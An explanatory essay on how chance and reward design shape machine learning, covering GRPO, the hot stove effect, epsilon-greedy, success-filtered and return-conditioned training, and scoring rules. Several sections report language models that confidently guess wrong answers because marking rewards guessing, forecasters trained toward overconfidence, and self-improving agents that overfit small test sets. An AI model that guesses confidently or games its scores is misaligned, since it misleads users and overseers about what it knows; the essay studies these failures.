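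The evidence for tolerance also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One of these models gained 21.4 points on a set of maths problems from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so a gain on that test is weak evidence that the rewards taught the model anything. The model may have improved because it had already seen the problems, as it could reconstruct more than half of them from their opening words.

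### Luck in the world

Fewer studies have tested genuine luck, but they support the averaging argument more directly. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a language model to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model output a probability, and its reward depended on the single result of a real experiment. With three policy-gradient methods, the model's probabilities ended up within about 4 percentage points of the actual frequencies, on average. Training never supplied the true probabilities, so the model must have learned from many individual results that were each partly luck.

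Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much luck can affect reward in a task with many steps. A small language model handled customer requests in a simulated office, where each eligible call to a software tool had a 25 percent chance of failing at random. At the start of training, which calls failed accounted for 33 to 38 percent of the variation in reward across attempts at the same request.

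Sakib then gave all eight attempts at a request the same schedule of faults, so no attempt could beat another by having an easier run. Final success under faults was 66.8 percent, compared with 61.8 percent when each attempt had its own faults. This is encouraging, but each setup had only three training runs, and the improvement over the course of training did not meet the standard Sakib had set in advance.

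### What averaging needs

Differences in reward have to stay proportional to differences in value. A designer can add the same amount to every reward, or double them all, without changing which action has the highest average reward. But capping losses can change the ranking. If she sets the lowest possible reward at −200, the reckless treatment, whose true value is 18.8, averages 0.99 × 120 + 0.01 × (−200) = 116.8 and scores higher than the sound one.

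Standard GRPO can do something similar without anyone intending it, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a group of two attempts, where one gives the reckless treatment and the other leaves the patient alone, this division turns any two unequal rewards into equal and opposite scores, say +1 and −1. The reckless treatment gets +1 in 99 groups out of 100 and −1 in the group with the catastrophe, so its average score is +0.98 and training favours it over doing nothing.

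Bereket and Leskovec found this problem when they used GRPO with this division. The gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies grew from about 4 points to 29, and leaving out the division fixed it. As the model's predictions gathered on one side of 50 percent, the rewards varied more when the unexpected result occurred, so the division shrank the penalty for overconfidence.

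Training also has to keep every run, including the failures, because a reckless treatment has a perfect record if its failures are deleted. And the system has to keep trying each option, because if it abandons the sound treatment after an early harm, it will never see the cures that would have corrected its estimate. In Rad and colleagues' model, a system that never gives a correct answer to a prompt can't learn one, however good the grader is.

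There must be enough cases to include the rare harms. Sixteen patients are plenty for the sound treatment, but after sixteen patients there is an 85 percent chance that the reckless one would look better than doing nothing. Even after a thousand patients, there is about a 22 percent chance of seven or fewer catastrophes, which would leave the reckless treatment's average above 40.

These figures also assume that each patient's luck is independent of the others'. Suppose the harm comes from contaminated batches of medicine, and all sixteen patients in the trial of the sound treatment get theirs from the same batch. Either all of them are cured or all are harmed, so the chance of a misleading average rises from 0.7 percent to 5 percent, the same as for one patient. A wrong answer key is an extreme case, because the same error recurs every time the system attempts the question. Sakib's shared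 faults avoid this problem because each group of attempts gets a new schedule.

Finally, the odds in training have to match the odds in use. The sound treatment is better than doing nothing only if it harms fewer than one patient in five. A system trained where the rate was one in twenty would keep prescribing it in a hospital where the rate was one in three. In Sakib's tests, systems trained with tools that never failed completed 56.4 percent of requests once the tools did fail, about five percentage points less than systems trained with independent faults.

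## How bad luck drives a learner away from a good option

Bad luck averages out only if the learner keeps collecting results, and a learner that chooses what to try may stop too soon. Suppose it gives the sound treatment to its first patient, who happens to be one of the 5% of patients the treatment harms. The treatment's record is now −200, while leaving patients alone is worth 40. If the learner always picks the option with the better record, it will never give the treatment again, so it will never get the results that could correct its estimate. From then on, each patient does 45 worse on average than with the treatment.

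The opposite mistake, favoring a bad option after good luck, doesn't last. A learner that gives John's drug B and sees a cure will give B to the next patient too, because the reward of 100 is higher than the safe drug's 60. It will soon see a death, and one death pulls B's average below 60 unless at least 27 cures came first.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one (*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*). Denrell and March argue that the effect makes learners avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk.

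A learner can still abandon the sound treatment after a good start. A learner that quits for good the first time the treatment's average falls below 40 has about a 21 percent chance of eventually quitting, compared with 0.7 percent for one that treats sixteen patients before comparing the averages.

A learner can come to underestimate an option just by trying it less often after bad results, even without abandoning it, as Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In one example, the option's results average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner looks at two results, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7 percent of them are below zero. If the first two results average +1, the ten that follow dilute them, and the expected final average is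 1/6. If they average −1, the single extra result dilutes them less, and the expected final average is −2/3.

Bad luck still has some effect on ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for the size of their samples. In Denrell's model, their beliefs are right on average, but most of them end up with a lower opinion of the option than they started with.

The evidence from people is mixed. Denrell's web page *Hot Stove Effect* cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. But Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the basic effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. They did find a related effect in an experiment where participants played beekeepers who had to work out which kinds of bee were dangerous.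 Participants who learned about a hive only if they tried to harvest its honey later chose correctly 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 81.5 percent for those who also found out about the hives they had avoided.

### A learner that comes to prefer certainty

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves that a standard algorithm, *epsilon-greedy*, has this problem. The algorithm tracks the average past reward of each option. In each round, it picks an option at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average. Designers usually reduce ε as evidence builds up.

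Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so a learner that compared only averages would have no reason to prefer either. Haupt and Narayanan prove that the probability of choosing the certain option nevertheless approaches one.

The certain option's average is always 0, so the bet looks better when its total winnings so far are positive and worse when they are negative. That total is a random walk that moves up or down by 1 each time the learner bets. While it is positive, the learner bets in nearly every round, and the total soon moves back towards zero. While it is negative, the learner bets only when it picks the bet while exploring, which has probability ε/2, or once in 200 rounds if ε is 1 percent. If the total needs ten bets to return to zero, it therefore takes about ten rounds when positive and about 2,000 when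 negative.

The walk is fair, but the learner spends most of its time on the losing side because the total hardly moves there. If ε stayed at 1 percent forever, the chance that the bet is ahead in any late round would settle at about 7 percent. That chance shrinks to zero as ε does.

The theorem requires the exploration rate, ε, to fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, as when ε is 1/t in round t. It also requires one option to have a fixed payoff that no other option beats on average, and the payoffs of the others to be symmetric. Haupt and Narayanan's simulations suggest that symmetry isn't essential. When no option had a fixed payoff, the algorithm still favoured the less variable ones, but not exclusively.

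The preference does no harm when the options are equally good on average. When the risky one is better, the preference lowers the learner's reward, but only temporarily. The learner never entirely stops exploring, so it eventually tries the risky option often enough for its average result to come close to the true value. This can take a very long time. With two options and ε at 1/t, the learner makes only about seven exploratory tries of the risky option in its first million rounds. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a choice between a guaranteed 0 and a risky option worth 0.1 on average, and found that the bias lasted well into the run. They worry that lenders' algorithms could turn away applicants from groups with more variable credit records, even if those applicants were more likely to repay.

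Steady exploration shortens the delay. A doctor's algorithm that kept ε at 10 percent would still give the sound treatment to one patient in twenty after an early harm. The treatment needs four cures to bring its average back up to 40, which would take about eighty patients at that rate.

For learners that give more weight to recent results, the bias can be permanent. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias in risky decision making*, describe a learner choosing between a certain payoff of 1 and a risky option that averages 1.5. After each result, the learner moves its estimate of the option it chose a fraction α of the way towards that result. A second number, β, sets how strongly it favours the option with the higher estimate. The learner ends up preferring the certain option whenever α(β + 1) is greater than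 2. If α is one half, this happens for any β above 3. Because its estimate of the risky option never settles, another bad result can always turn it away from that option.

### Two corrections

One of the two ways Haupt and Narayanan offer to make epsilon-greedy risk-neutral is to divide each reward by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that option. The reward from a bet chosen with probability 0.005 is then multiplied by about fourteen. While the bet's total is negative, it still changes rarely, but it changes more each time, and the two effects cancel. Their theorem covers two options, one with a certain reward, and requires ε to shrink more slowly than 1/√t. When they added a third option in a simulation, the correction no longer worked.

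Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way to remove bias from an estimate, makes the algorithm favour risk. The same bet would count 200 times as much, so the total would move too far while it was negative.

The other correction is an *optimism bonus*. The algorithm adds ρ × √(log t / N) to each option's average, where t is the round, N is the number of times it has tried the option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. An option's bonus grows while the algorithm doesn't choose it. With ρ at 2, a learner that lost its first bet and then took the certain 0 four times would bet again in the sixth round. The bonus works for any number of equally good options, provided ρ is large enough.

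Both corrections make the learner give more attention to options it has neglected. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but they warn that all such protection also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

### When the losses are rare

*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) shows that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a certain payoff to a symmetric gamble with the same average, even if it learns optimally. Many risks are not symmetric like the fair bet, however. If the gamble is *negatively skewed*, with frequent small gains and rare large losses, the learner can instead come to prefer risk.

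Most results from such a gamble are better than its average, so most learners overrate it at first. The reckless treatment is an extreme case. About 82 percent of the time, a doctor who gave it to everyone and judged it by the last twenty patients would find no catastrophe among them and would value it at 120 instead of 18.8. The sound treatment is skewed in the same direction, which is why nearly four in five of the learners who might have quit never do. Many more of them would quit a treatment that failed half the time and succeeded spectacularly the other half.

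Later work partly supports this. The simulations in *Experiential Learning, Competitive Selection, and Downside Risk* also produced a weak long-run preference for options with rare large losses. In *Reply to Vanunu and Newell*, Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2025) report that people learning from experience often choose negatively skewed options, which they attribute to people comparing results and picking whichever option wins most often. That explanation doesn't require anyone to avoid an option after a bad result, so the choices alone are weak evidence for Denrell's mechanism.

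### Systems that adjust probabilities

Policy gradients, which some developers use to train language models, work differently from epsilon-greedy. A policy-gradient system stores the probability of choosing each option rather than its average result, and one bad result usually changes these probabilities only a little. With the small step size used earlier, the system still gives the sound treatment to almost half of its next patients after a harm. It also learns from untreated patients, because their below-average results make it more likely to treat the next patient. In epsilon-greedy, results from one option never change the average of another.

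A policy-gradient system still shows a weaker form of the hot stove effect, because it learns slowly about anything it rarely does. If it treats patients with probability p, the average correction to its log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at 1 percent than at 50 percent. With the step size of 0.1, a single harm left p at two in a million, where the average correction is about 125,000 times smaller than at 50 percent.

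In theory the system still recovers. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the basic method never lets an option's probability fall faster than about 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so the system tries every option infinitely often. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant step size and proves that the system eventually settles on the best option. In its simulations with four options, however, one run in ten at a very large step size was still stuck near a worse option after a million steps, as were three in ten at a larger one. Both proofs cover only single, repeated choices and assume that no two options have the same average reward, so they don't settle whether the method would also come to prefer a certain 0 to a fair bet.

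Faster variants can lose the guarantee. *Natural policy gradient* rescales the updates so that progress doesn't slow down as the policy becomes more certain. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) analyzes it with two options that give rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline set below zero. Both rewards are above the baseline, so choosing either option makes the system more likely to choose it again, and the system has a positive probability of picking the worse option forever. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) traces such failures to how quickly a method commits to an option it happens to sample several times in a row.

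### A right answer that rarely comes up

GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts and p is the probability that each succeeds. For groups of eight, that is under 1 percent when p is one half and 92 percent when p is one in a hundred. In published training records, 44 percent of groups were of this kind.

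The system can also learn from a group that lacks a rare correct answer. *F-GRPO* (2026) and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) both show that the missing answer then tends to become less likely, because the successful answers in the group become more likely.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a normal locked chest four times in five, but one chest in twenty has changed and opens only with another tool, such as a hammer. After one failure with the key, the chance that the chest has changed is 21 percent, and after two it is 57 percent. With one try left, a player should switch to the hammer once that chance passes 44 percent, so the sensible policy is to try the key twice and switch if both tries fail.

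Training the models only on whether they got out of the room moved them towards this policy, which the evidence supported, when they had often seen players switch. Training lowered the probability they gave to the hammer after one failure from 22 percent to 10 percent, and raised it after two failures from 56 percent to 77 percent.

The researchers then made timely switching rare in the games the models first learned from. Of 210 training runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine chests and other obstacles tested, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some of them. When at most one in 232 decisions in those first games showed the switch, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even cut the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

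The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when this number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was 35, and a 90% chance when it was 80.

When the total number of attempts was fixed, making more attempts at each problem didn't help because it left fewer groups that could succeed. Nine runs in ten succeeded with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only one in ten with groups of 256. The groups of 256 covered just 400 problems. Only about twenty of those would have had a changed obstacle, so only about twenty groups could succeed. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the successes from one run in ten to all ten.

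These models had at most 85 million parameters and operated in an artificial world, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested only GRPO. They expect the threshold of 35 to differ elsewhere, and in their tests lower learning rates doubled or tripled it. The experiments show one half of the hot stove effect, in which a system that seldom tries a good option gets too little evidence to start using it. They don't show a model abandoning the hammer after an unlucky result, because the hammer always works on a changed chest.

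More training fixed most of the failures. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. When the researchers continued 30 failed runs, 21 succeeded. Splitting the same amount of training into fresh starts worked less well than one long run. Nine of ten models succeeded in one long run, but only three of ten succeeded in any of eight short ones.

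## How keeping only successful attempts rewards gambling

A learner that favours drug B after one lucky cure soon corrects itself, because B kills half of the patients who take it. Some training methods prevent this correction because they collect many attempts, or *runs*, and train a system to copy only the ones that ended well.

Developers of language models often do this by filtering. A model attempts many tasks, a checker picks out the successes, and the developers train a model further on those. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, and the developers trained another model on the 40,820 runs that passed every test.

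*Return-conditioned* models also learn from the failures, but with much the same effect. The best known, Decision Transformer (2021), learns to predict each action from the situation and the *return*, the total reward the run went on to earn. The user then asks for a high return, and the model picks the actions that tended to come before one.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes both methods as one, with the motto "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". By Bayes' rule, the copy chooses action a in situation s with probability

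π₊(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

where π is the policy that produced the runs. Each action becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it succeeded.

Suppose a system gives patients like John each of the three drugs equally often, and its designers train a copy on only the runs that end in a complete cure. The safe drug never cures anyone completely, so the copy will give only B or C and kill half of its patients. Awarding one point for the objectively right drug makes the same mistake. If the designers also count relief as a success, half of the runs they keep will have used the safe drug. The copy then averages 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−450) = −195, which is better than the original system's −280 but far below the 60 that the safe drug guarantees.

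### Why more data doesn't help

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a choice among three actions. The system that collects the data picks each action equally often. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time and −6 the other half, so it averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but its reward is never exactly 1.

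Now ask a return-conditioned model for a return of 1. All of the safe runs earned 1, and so did half of the runs that took the −2.5 gamble, so a third of the runs that earned 1 were gambles. The model copies these proportions and averages

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although the safe action would have earned 1 every time. More data only makes the model surer of the one-third figure, which is already correct. What the model gets wrong is the gamble's odds, because in the runs it copies, the gamble always wins.

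Collecting new runs with the copy and filtering again helps here. The ratio of gambles to safe choices halves each time, from 1:2 to 1:4 to 1:8, because the safe action earns 1 twice as often. But this works only when the better action also succeeds more often.

### Which targets can be copied reliably

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which targets this kind of copying can reach every time. Write I(τ) for the label on a run τ, such as its return, and z for the target. The copy reaches z reliably if and only if, at every step t,

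p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, I(τ) = z)

The left side is the probability of the next situation, given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same probability among runs that reached the target. If they are equal, knowing that a run reached its target tells us nothing about how chance events in the environment turned out. A target return of 1 fails this test, because the gamble wins half the time overall but every time among runs that earned 1.

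The condition is sufficient. The copy takes each action as often as the successful runs did, so if the environment also responds as it did in those runs, the copy's runs will have the same distribution as the successful ones and will also reach the target.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that can use the whole history of the run. An earlier draft claimed that the policy needed only the latest situation, until *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) gave a counterexample.

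### Labelling runs by their group's average

Paster and colleagues repair the method by changing the labels. Their algorithm, ESPER, sorts runs into groups that reflect what the system did but not how lucky it was. One neural network assigns the groups, and a second predicts what the environment will do next, using the group as one of its inputs. Training adjusts the first network so that the groups don't help with this prediction but still carry information about the system's actions. Without that second goal, the network could put every run in one group.

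ESPER then labels each run with the average return of its group and trains the model on these labels. In the gambling example, each action can have its own group. The gamble's wins and losses both get the label −2.5, so asking the model for a return of 1 produces only the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the training data came from a player that kept stacking pieces there, hoping the opponent would not block them. The other game was a short version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The table gives the best average reward for each method, where the maximum is 1. One of the methods, Conservative Q-Learning, estimates the value of actions instead of copying successful runs.

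| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for Decision Transformer is uncertain, because the paper's text puts it at no more than 0.2. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. In 2048, using all 5 million steps of play instead of 5 percent of them did not improve the return-conditioned model, which supports the claim about data.

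ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its results can depend on the training settings. *Dichotomy of Control* adds that two very different behaviors can have the same average return, and the model may then blend them.

The problem with luck was partly known before 2022. According to *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2019 paper on a forerunner of Decision Transformer already used expected returns where chance was involved. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) showed that the approach needs stricter assumptions than methods that calculate values. One of these, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that the environment is nearly deterministic. Most standard tests, such as Atari games and simulated robots, met that condition,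 so the flaw rarely showed.

### Choosing what counts as success

Russo proves that copying successes exactly never lowers the success rate, but the gain can be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, one round of copying raises the overall rate from 50 percent to 50.005 percent.

A system can succeed more often while its results get worse on average. Suppose that for the second patient, "success" means any result better than no treatment. The reckless treatment succeeds 99 percent of the time and the sound one 95 percent. If a system starts by choosing each treatment half the time and copies its successes for fifty rounds, it will end up giving the reckless treatment to 89 percent of patients. Each round raises the success rate but lowers the average value.

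Raising the threshold for keeping an attempt can help up to a point. In Russo's example, 99 options average 0.5 with very variable results, and one option reliably gives about 0.9. A fairly high threshold picks out the reliable option, but a threshold very close to 1 favours the variable ones because they pass it more often, so the average reward falls.

Russo also describes a filter that can't go wrong in this way. It keeps each run with a probability that rises linearly with the run's value, from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. If the catastrophe is worth −10,000 and the best result 120, the filter would keep 99.7 percent of the sound treatments, 99.2 percent of the untreated patients and 99.0 percent of the reckless treatments. This ranks the three choices correctly, but one round would raise the sound treatment's share only from a third to 33.5 percent.

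Some developers deliberately train models for the best result of several attempts. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) explains that failures then go unpenalised as long as one attempt does well, which encourages variable behaviour. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that the best policy becomes more tolerant of risk as the number of attempts grows. If only the best result among five patients like John counted, gambling on B would average 31/32 × 100 + 1/32 × (−1,000) = 65.6, which beats the safe drug's 60. This training suits a system whose users can test five programs and keep the best, but not medical decisions, where every patient's outcome matters.

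### Do language-model agents learn to gamble?

When a language model writes an answer, its surroundings add no randomness, because each word it picks is added to the text. Russo points out that this removes the problem with unrepeatable luck. But a model can still guess a fixed answer that it doesn't know, as Jill might guess which drug is the cure, and filtering will keep the correct guesses. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) tried to limit this by favouring questions on which the kept attempts agreed with one another.

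*AgentLens* (2026) examined how often coding agents succeed by luck. Depending on the model, between 0.5 and 23.2 percent of successful runs were "lucky passes", which reached a correct program by a poor process, such as repeating similar actions until one worked. The luck is mostly in the agent's search, and the finished program would pass again. A model trained to copy these runs might therefore learn wasteful habits without learning to take bad bets.

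Card games involve chance. In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the winners' moves in eight games. One model's win rate in the Chinese game DouDizhu rose from 9 to 81 percent. Most of the data came from strong players, whose moves tend to be sound whether they win or lose, so keeping only the winners' moves let in few lucky blunders.

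The filter may still have done some harm. In DouDizhu, two "farmers" play as a team against a "landlord", and when the farmers win, the filter keeps the weaker partner's moves too. A larger model won 86 percent of games as landlord but only 57 percent as farmer, and Wang and colleagues suspect the filter is the cause. But a smaller model trained on the same data won 78 percent as farmer, so the filter can't be the whole explanation. The filter also removed every fold from the two-player poker data, because a player who folds loses the hand. The poker tests were unlikely to show whether this hurt the models' play, because the opponents played at random.

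Forecasting gives more direct evidence. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had models make two forecasts for each of 9,427 questions and trained them to prefer the one closer to the outcome. This favours overstatement because, if an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 90 percent will be closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70 percent seven times in ten.

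One model, Phi-4, became more accurate overall. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.221 to 0.200, compared with 0.214 for a version trained on randomized rankings. The share of forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the result rose from 21 to 36 percent, but the share more than 71 points off also rose, from 7.3 to 8.9 percent. Bolder forecasts would explain both changes, but Turtel and colleagues didn't test for this.

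Agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions also select for luck, because they usually keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of test questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found that with 16 questions, final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

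Other agents write themselves lessons after each task. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave eleven models a choice between two tools, along with a log showing which had been more reliable. After an unlucky failure of the better tool, models that read a lesson about the failure chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for those that read an irrelevant note. After a lucky success of the worse tool, the lesson made almost no difference. This looks more like the hot stove effect than gambling. Nakayashiki suggests that the instruction to explain what had gone wrong after a failure may be partly responsible.

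The direct test would be to train an agent on filtered runs from a task where a bad bet usually pays off, but none of these studies does this. The theory predicts that such an agent would learn to take the bet, and the forecasting results are consistent with that prediction.

### Disasters that never appear in the data

Learning from every run fixes the problem with filtering only if some of the runs fail. Fifty trials of the reckless treatment have a 60.5 percent chance of producing no catastrophe. Every result is then 120, and the reckless treatment looks better than the sound one, which can't average more than 100. With no failures to filter out, learning from every run gives the same average as learning only from successes. The usual measure of uncertainty doesn't reveal the risk either, because it is based on how much the results vary, and these are all the same.

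If a catastrophe does occur, the average drops to −82.4 or lower. Fifty trials therefore never give an estimate close to the true value of 18.8.

A much larger sample would help, but the size needed depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If a catastrophe counts as −10,000, the reckless treatment beats the sound one only if it causes a catastrophe in fewer than one patient in 289. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 865 trials in a row without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad, the same test would take about 8,600 trials.

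A formula that Nakayashiki uses for samples in which every result is the same shows how much depends on the worst case. If all n results equal v and the worst possible result is a, the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the true average is

v − (v − a) × (1 − 0.025^(1/n))

After fifty results of 120, the lower end is about 97 if nothing worse than −200 can happen, and about −600 if −10,000 is possible. The reckless treatment is safely better than the sound one's 85 in the first case, but may be a terrible choice in the second. The fifty results are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

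Someone therefore has to know from another source what the worst case is and roughly how often it happens. A microbiologist might know how the infection spreads, or other hospitals might have records of similar treatments. With a good simulator, the designer could make the infection more common and correct for this afterwards. If half of the simulated patients start an outbreak, she can multiply the score of each catastrophe by 0.01/0.5 and that of each good result by 0.99/0.5, and the average is then 18.8. But she still has to know the true rate of 1 percent to make the correction.

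Once she has estimated the rate of the catastrophe and the size of the loss, she can give the system a reward of 18.8 whenever it chooses the reckless treatment, whatever happens to the patient. The system then learns to avoid the treatment without anyone suffering the catastrophe. But if her estimate is wrong and the true rate is one in a thousand, the treatment is worth about 110, and she will have trained the system to refuse its best option.

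## How marking rules favour guessing and overconfidence

Training can favour gambles even when it keeps every attempt and marks each one accurately. Developers often give a language model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so the model does best by always guessing, however little it knows. The one-point rule that led a system to give John drug B or C has the same flaw, and the safe drug in that example corresponds to "I don't know" here.

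Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that one reason language models confidently state falsehoods, or hallucinate, is that marking rules reward only right answers. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so when only right answers score, even a random guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

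The paper proves that abstaining is never the best response under this marking, whatever the question and whatever one believes about the answer, because at least one answer has some chance of being right and abstaining always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, though possibly less than for an answer containing some invented facts.

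Wrong answers also come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Many facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, appear in that text only once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but right-or-wrong marking doesn't reward that.

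### A penalty for wrong answers

Exam boards have long dealt with guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × k

This is more than zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
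|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The same formula explains why Jill would have to be about 96 percent sure of drug B before prescribing it. Compared with the safe drug, drug B gains 40 if it cures the patient and loses 1,060 if the patient dies, so k is 26.5.

The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. How cautious a model should be depends on the penalty, so they propose stating it in the question. An equivalent scheme gives partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.75 and a wrong answer scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75 percent likely to be correct.

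They tested the effect of marking on four leading models of the time, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table compares the models' scores with and without this check.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score when errors cost 1 | Same score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
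| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 percent of questions to 14 percent, but it also lowered accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models. When the questions stated how errors would be marked, a version of the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

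Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something.

This experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training, so it doesn't measure how training with a different reward would change a model's behaviour. It is still good evidence that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard.

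### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did change the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has a model give an answer and a number q for how likely the answer is to be right. The reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the *Brier score*, which forecasters have used since 1950. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability.

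Suppose the model's best answer has a 30 percent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Right-or-wrong marking would give an average score of 0.3 in every row. With RLCR, the model's average score is highest when it states 30 percent confidence.

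The average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence. When the stated confidence equals p, the second term is zero and the reward is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of zero would be a perfect forecast, but its reward would be zero.

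Some other proper scoring rules fail here. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If it replaced the squared error, an honest answer with a 30 percent chance of being right would get an average reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The model would do better by being wrong on purpose unless it was at least about 65 percent sure. Damani and colleagues prove that the scheme works for proper scoring rules with suitably bounded penalties, but the log score's penalties are unbounded.

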